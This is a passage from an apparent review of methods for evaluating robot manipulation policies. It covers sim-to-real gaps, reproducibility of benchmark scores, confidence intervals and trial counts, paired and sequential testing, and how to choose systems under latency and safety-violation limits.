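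The results provide almost no evidence on how WAMs compare with VLAs on real robots. *RoboDojo* ranks 30 policies in simulation, including four systems whose developers present them as WAMs, but its real-robot table includes none of the four. The best of them in simulation, X-WAM, succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.9% for π0.5 and 8.8% for the leader, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. Fast-WAM succeeded 2.0% of the time, though it scored more than 96% on LIBERO. Experts who controlled the simulated robot themselves succeeded 76% of the time, so the tasks are feasible.

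World models show a similar gap between simulated and real results. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Shang and colleagues used six world models to control robots in two simulators and a real two-armed robot. Success rates in the two simulators were correlated with each other, but much less so with success rates on the real robot. CogVideoX had the highest average success rate on the two real tasks, 25%, but scored 2% on the LIBERO task. TesserAct led on LIBERO with 38% and averaged 15% on the real tasks. The scores on each real task are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials per task, so some of this disagreement is probably due to chance.

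### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

Real trials are slow and simulated ones are biased, but a study can combine them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with a method called prediction-powered inference. It runs a policy in many simulated scenes, then picks some of those scenes at random and repeats them on the real robot. The repeated scenes show how far off the simulator is. In its simplest form, the corrected success rate is

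$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - s_i\right)$$

where $s$ is the simulated result for a scene (1 for success, 0 for failure), $y$ is the real result, $N$ is the number of simulated scenes and $n$ is the number repeated on the real robot.

Suppose a policy puts the pot on the stove in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. We repeat 50 of these scenes with a real pot, and the policy succeeds in 33 of them, compared with 39 in simulation. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 12 percentage points in these 50 scenes, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 68%.

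Simulated trials help more when their results agree with the real ones in more scenes. Suppose the results disagree in eight of the 50 scenes, seven where only the simulated robot succeeded and one where only the real one did. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about 5.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the 50 real trials alone. Without the simulator, reaching the same precision would take about 73 real trials. If the results disagreed in 22 scenes, 14 one way and eight the other, the average correction would still be 12 points, but the standard error would rise to about 9 points. Ignoring the simulator, or at least giving its results less weight, would then produce a more precise estimate.

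A simulator could match the average success rate of every policy and still be wrong about which scenes each policy fails in, so a high correlation across policies is not enough. Studies of learned simulators should also report agreement for individual episodes, as *WorldOracle* does for individual grasps and pours.

Each system also needs its own real trials. A correction measured on π0.5 can't be applied to Fast-WAM, because the simulator may overrate them by different amounts. If both systems get real trials in randomly chosen scenes, the method corrects for this difference on average, including any part that comes from a shared backbone. The method works with either kind of simulator and doesn't require knowing why a world model overrates a policy.

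## Repeating results, stating uncertainty and ranking systems

The VLA π0 has two scores on LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues reported a total score of 53.6% when they introduced the benchmark in 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested the model's JAX implementation for their 2026 robustness study and got 69.4%.

| Condition | π0 as first published (%) | π0 rerun in JAX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean LIBERO | 94.2 | 91.3 |
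| Camera | 13.8 | 61.0 |
| Start position | 6.0 | 40.8 |
| Language | 58.8 | 63.5 |
| Light | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Background | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| Noise | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| Layout | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Total | 53.6 | 69.4 |

Most of the gap comes from camera changes and start positions. The rerun scored only slightly lower on clean LIBERO, so testing on those tasks alone would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention a known performance gap between the JAX and PyTorch versions of the π models, but they don't trace the cause of this gap.

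The two totals differ by 15.8 points, more than four times π0.5's 3.5-point lead over Cosmos Policy in the same study. With 10,030 test cases, chance shifts the difference between two systems by only about a point either way. Adding test cases doesn't help if the software is set up wrongly, because the same error affects every episode.

There is some independent support for ranking π0.5 above Cosmos Policy. Wang and colleagues reran both for *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, and π0.5 led by an average of 4.8 points over the six non-language factors, compared with 3.4 points in Zhang and colleagues' figures. The two studies' results still differ in detail, with Cosmos Policy scoring 63.3% on unfamiliar start positions in one and 52.6% in the other.

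In October, *PLaW-VLA* (2026) still listed the lower, published π0 score as a baseline. Its own total of 72.7% is 19 points above that score and 3 points above the rerun. In the same month, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported the best total in its comparison, 87.8%, which is 2.1 points above π0.5. A lead that small is weak evidence of a better system until someone reruns both in the same software.

### What a run record has to hold

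Wang and colleagues give every system they test one of three grades. A protocol-faithful run keeps the official tasks, success rules, inputs, actions and averaging, and its score can be traced to a specific command, checkpoint and log. A near-reproduction departs from the official procedure in ways the researchers disclose. A run marked pending verification hasn't yet passed their checklist. The grade doesn't depend on the score, so a system with a high score can have a weak grade.

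A strict ranking can include only runs that follow the protocol faithfully. π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and Fast-WAM qualify, UnifoLM-VLA-0 is a near-reproduction, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Cosmos Policy are pending. The strict ranking therefore compares two VLAs and one WAM, and it excludes the comparison between π0.5 and Cosmos Policy.

The run record behind each grade should contain:

- the code repository and exact version, and an identifier for the checkpoint;
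- the benchmark version, the tasks and the number of trials;
- the full launch command and the random seed;
- the hardware and the versions of the main software packages;
- the raw log, the latency and the peak memory;
- whether the run finished, failed or stopped partway.

The record includes failed runs because otherwise a system that works on the third attempt looks as easy to use as one that works on the first. Such a record wouldn't have prevented the two π0 scores from differing, but it would have let someone rerun both versions and find where they diverge.

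### Settings that papers leave out

In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built shared testing software and used it to try to reproduce published results from six VLA codebases. On LIBERO, five of the six came within a point of the published score, and GR00T N1.6 came 2.1 points below it. The gaps were mostly larger on SimplerEnv, where X-VLA was 1 point below its published score, DB-CogACT was 6 points below and GR00T N1.6 was 8 points below. DB-CogACT's shortfall could be due to chance, because the test used only 24 episodes on each of four tasks.

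Reaching even this level of agreement took detective work, because one wrong setting could ruin a score.

| System and test | Wrong setting | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO | Source of the robot's state readings | 97.8 | 42 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Long | Convention for describing rotations | 95 | 56 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | Convention for describing rotations | 97 | 83 |
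| GR00T N1.6, SimplerEnv | Gripper position missing from the input | 59.7 | 0 |

An error that lowers a score to 83% is more dangerous than one that lowers it to 0%, because 83% looks like an ordinary result from a slightly weaker system. Leaving out an image crop that OpenVLA's paper doesn't document lowers the score by only about 3 points, and few people would investigate such a small drop. Researchers also have more reason to investigate a low score for their own system than for a rival's, so undetected errors probably lower baseline scores more often.

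Choi and colleagues also collected 657 published results covering more than 509 models. They found that 81% of the models had results on only one benchmark, and 6% on three or more. Simulated tests, at least, now take much less time to repeat. By running 50 simulators at once and grouping calls to the model, Choi and colleagues cut a 2,000-episode LIBERO test from about 14 hours to 18 minutes.

### The missing 14-billion-parameter WAM

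Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested DreamZero. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes it as a WAM that predicts future video and actions together and feeds real camera images back into its memory as the robot moves. Its backbone has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the largest video backbone in either comparison.

The two studies give different reasons. Zhang and colleagues rejected a released checkpoint because of the retraining cost and slow start mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues say that no publicly executable checkpoint existed in July 2026, four months after the other study appeared. Perhaps they meant one that could run LIBERO tasks, as their rules required, but neither paper makes this clear.

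The resources needed to retrain a model are a good reason to leave it out. Slow startup is a weaker reason, since a server that stays on only has to start once. Because the two comparisons exclude DreamZero, they don't show whether a much larger WAM would generalise better.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a robot puts the pot on the stove in 14 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 70%, but its true rate could be quite different. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, which Ma and colleagues use in *RoboSeed*, is the Wilson interval:

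$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96. For 14 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the data are compatible with a robot that fails about half the time and with one that fails about 15% of the time.

Comparing two systems takes more trials, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each system needs roughly

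$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290 trials per system. Telling 50% from 80% takes only 36, while telling 97% from 98% takes about 3,800, almost twice the length of a standard LIBERO test.

Real-robot studies usually run few trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) put the feasible number at about 10 to 60 per setting in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* With 20 trials each, a robot with a true success rate of 70% will match or beat one with a true rate of 80% in about three comparisons out of ten.

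### Testing both systems on the same scenes

Researchers can often use fewer trials if both systems start from the same arrangements of objects. Some arrangements are hard for any robot, such as a pot with its handle against the wall, and a system that gets more of them looks worse than it is. Pairing the trials removes this source of luck. Only the scenes where the two systems get different results then help show which is better.

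Testing two systems on the same scenes can make the comparison more precise. Suppose system A succeeds in 80 of 100 scenes and system B in 70. If each had its own random scenes, the standard error of the 10-point gap would be about 6 points, so the gap could be chance. If they shared the scenes, and A alone succeeded in 12 and B alone in 2, the standard error would fall to 3.6 points. Two equally good systems would split those 14 disagreements at least this unevenly only about 1% of the time. Sharing scenes helps much less when the two systems' failures are unrelated.

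Yu and colleagues report paired results for JAM and its image-generating counterparts on about 240 LIBERO-Plus camera cases. With the ImageWAM architecture, only JAM succeeded in 71 cases and only the image-generating version succeeded in 9, so the two checkpoints clearly differ. With the Fast-WAM architecture, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference in overall success. The two Fast-WAM policies had nearly identical success rates of 25.4% and 24.2%, but their results differed in a quarter of the cases, which the averages alone don't show.

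### Episodes, tasks and training runs

Each clean LIBERO score in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* comes from 6,000 episodes that cover only 40 tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the same 2,000 starting arrangements three times, so the second and third runs mostly measure how much the simulator and the policy vary when nothing else changes.

If the 6,000 episodes were independent, a score of 97% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. A prediction for new tasks of the same kind must also allow for differences between tasks. If a system's success rates on the 40 tasks have a standard deviation of 5 points, that margin is about 1.5 points, however many times each task is repeated. All six systems in the study score within 1.58 points of each other. Even the wider margin applies only to tasks like LIBERO's, which use one type of arm in one family of simulated scenes.

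The same clustering occurs on real robots. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested nine policies three times on each of 90 scenes and published the result of every trial. On one towel-folding task with unfamiliar conditions, ACT, a small policy trained from demonstrations, succeeded in 9 of 15 trials. Its successes in the five scenes were 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 out of three, so testing only the two easiest scenes would have given a success rate of 100%.

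A random seed can also control either the test or the training. Wang and colleagues' seeds affect the test, while the checkpoint stays the same. A training seed affects how the model learns, for example by changing the order of its training examples, and produces a new checkpoint. Showing that one training method beats another requires several training seeds, because a single checkpoint may have turned out well by chance.

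*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) repeats its main comparison over three training seeds. On LIBERO-Plus camera changes, its method averages 87.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and a control trained on the same data averages 79.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 7.4-point gain is far larger than either standard deviation. On ordinary camera positions, the 0.6-point gain is within the variation between seeds. Training a large WAM three times takes a lot of compute, which is presumably why most comparisons use one checkpoint per system. Their results apply to those checkpoints and are weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

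### Many comparisons and early looks

Comparing six systems in pairs takes 15 tests. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference at the usual 5% level would be 54%. The actual chance is lower because the pairs share systems, but it is still well above 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test needs much stronger evidence to show a difference. If the researchers compare the systems separately under each of seven kinds of perturbation, the 15 tests become 105.

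Checking the results early creates the same problem. Suppose a team runs 20 trials, finds no clear winner, runs 20 more and tests again. Each test is another chance for luck to produce an apparent winner. With five evenly spaced checks, an ordinary 5% test gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. Snyder and colleagues point out that adding trials to an inconclusive result is a form of p-hacking, even when unintentional.

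The STEP method lets a team check results before all the trials are done by planning for those checks. The team first chooses a maximum number of trials and a false-alarm rate. After each pair of trials, it uses the two policies' success counts to decide whether to declare one better or run another pair. The thresholds for declaring a winner keep the total risk of a false alarm across all checks below the chosen rate. A large difference can end the experiment after a few trials. If there is still no clear winner at the maximum, the team declares none. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

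### A blind test of large behaviour models

The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute applied most of these ideas in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team studied whether pretraining on many tasks improves a robot policy. It pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on individual tasks, and compared them with policies that learned each task from scratch.

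The real-robot trials ran in small groups:

1. The operator matched the scene to a picture of the intended starting arrangement, as in *RoboDojo*.
2. Every policy ran once from that scene, in random order, and the operator reset the scene after each run.
3. The operator, who didn't know which policy was running, recorded whether it succeeded and answered yes-or-no questions about its progress.
4. The next group used a new starting scene.

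Each policy got 50 real trials per task and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials. They disagreed with the original record on 2.3% of successes and 6.25% of the progress questions, and the team corrected five trials.

For success rates, the team used a sequential test with a Bonferroni correction, then gave each policy one or more letters. Policies that share a letter can't be reliably told apart. This represents the results more accurately than a numbered ranking, which has to put one system above another even when the data don't support that order.

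Across all tasks, the fine-tuned policies beat the single-task ones. In simulation, they were clearly better on three of 16 tasks from the pretraining data, clearly worse on one and indistinguishable on the other 12. Under changed conditions, they were clearly better on ten. Policies that were indistinguishable in these tests may still differ in success rate. When success rates are near 50%, 200 unpaired trials per policy give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 points, while 50 trials give the same chance of detecting a gap of about 27.

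The team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50% so that policies had room to differ, as they no longer do on clean LIBERO. After the tests, it found and disclosed a mistake in how it had normalised the pretraining data. The intervals don't include variation between training runs. The correction for multiple comparisons covers the policies within a task but not the number of tasks, so a few of the single-task differences may be false positives. None of the policies was a WAM, but the procedure would work equally well for one.

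### One overall score or several

Even with reliable measurements, evaluators must decide whether a more successful robot is better than a cheaper or faster one. In *RoboSeed*, Ma and colleagues do this by scoring each checkpoint from 0 to 100 on five scales and combining the scores using one of three sets of weights.

| Score | Based on | Balanced weight | Weight if training is limited | Weight if deployment is limited |
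|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success in RoboTwin's tidy and randomised scenes | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Training affordability | GPU-hours for fine-tuning | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Deployment affordability | File size, peak memory and 95th-percentile latency | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Research value | Four yes-or-no checks, such as a controlled test of the main mechanism | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Reproduction evidence | Five yes-or-no checks, such as complete results from three training seeds | 15% | 15% | 15% |

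They convert each cost $x$ into a score using two fixed anchors, a low cost $a$ that earns 100 points and a high cost $b$ that earns none:

$$F(x; a, b) = 100 \times \frac{\log(b/x)}{\log(b/a)}$$

A system that uses less of a resource than the lower anchor scores 100, and one that uses more than the upper anchor scores 0. For training, the anchors are 64 and 1,024 GPU-hours, so each doubling between them loses 25 points. Because the anchors are fixed, adding a new system leaves the existing scores unchanged, whereas scaling between the lowest and highest usage in the list could change them.

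The weights are harder to defend, and they can decide which model wins. Under the balanced weights, halving the training compute adds 5 points to the overall score, as much as raising the success rate by 17 percentage points. Among the ABot-M0 versions that Ma and colleagues trained on RoboTwin, the one with the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 backbone succeeds 80.6% of the time and the 2-billion version 84.1%. If we leave out the resources used in deployment, the smaller version has the higher balanced score because it took fewer GPU-hours to train. The larger one would win if capability counted a little over twice as much as training compute, instead of one and a half times as much.

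Two of the five scores describe the evidence about a robot rather than the robot itself. Passing one more reproduction check counts as much as 10 points of success. That may suit a researcher choosing what to study next, but a buyer would do better to treat weak evidence as a reason for caution. None of the five scores measures constraint violations.

The framework has not yet produced an overall ranking because Ma and colleagues lacked the memory and latency measurements for all 12 checkpoints. They left the overall scores blank instead of guessing. They also check first whether a system can do the job. LiLa-WAM succeeded in 222 of 250 tidy RoboTwin episodes after local training, but the tested version does not use written instructions. It selects a stored visual description of the task by name, so it is unsuitable for a robot that has to take new requests, regardless of its score.

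Wang and colleagues decline to combine their measurements into a single score. They argue that no objective weighting can settle how to trade robustness against latency or memory, and that an average would hide these trade-offs. They report rank correlations of −0.37 between clean and perturbed success, 0.77 between clean success and success on reworded instructions, and 0.09 between perturbed success and success on reworded instructions. None of these is statistically significant, because with only six systems a correlation has to reach about 0.89. The argument about weighting doesn't depend on these correlations, because a warehouse and a home kitchen have different priorities.

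Separate scores are a better default for a benchmark than a single total, because readers can combine the scores using their own weights but can't recover them from the total. However, a buyer who has to choose one robot still needs a rule for doing so, which the scores alone don't provide.

### Limits first, then success

One workable rule is to set the limits the application requires, discard the systems that don't meet them, and choose the most successful of the rest. Ma and colleagues do this with training compute. With at most 200 GPU-hours and at least 80% success, they would choose the 0.8-billion-parameter version of ABot-M0. With at most 300 GPU-hours and at least 85% success, they would choose a 4-billion-parameter one.

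The same method works for latency and violations. Suppose a company tests four invented pipelines on putting pots on stoves, with 500 episodes each.

| Pipeline | Success (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) | Upper end of 95% interval (%) | 95th-percentile latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model planner | 92 | 3 | 4.9 | 900 |
| Large VLA | 88 | 7 | 9.6 | 120 |
| Large VLA with safety filter | 81 | 2 | 3.6 | 140 |
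| Small VLA | 76 | 6 | 8.4 | 40 |

If the pots stay still, the company might accept a full second of latency but allow violations in at most 5% of episodes. The planner and the filtered VLA both qualify, and the planner has the higher success rate. If people sometimes move the pots, the company might lower the latency limit to 150 ms, which leaves only the filtered VLA. If the pots are also empty and unbreakable, it might accept violations in 10% of episodes, and the unfiltered VLA becomes the best choice. If it also lowers the latency limit to 50 ms, only the small VLA qualifies. No system meets limits of 50 ms and 5%, so the company should keep looking, even though a ranking by overall score would still put one system first.

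The company should compare its violation limit with the upper end of the interval, not with the observed rate. If it had run only 200 episodes and seen the same rates, the upper ends for the planner and the filtered VLA would have been 6.4% and just over 5%. Neither would have met the 5% limit, and the company would have needed to run more tests. It should also use the upper end for a system with no observed violations, because the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ after $n$ episodes.

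Hard limits can also be too rigid. A limit of 150 ms rejects a system that takes 151 ms, even if it succeeds far more often than the systems that meet the limit. The company should therefore repeat the selection with slightly looser and tighter limits. If the winner changes, the company should check how firm the limit is before buying the robot.
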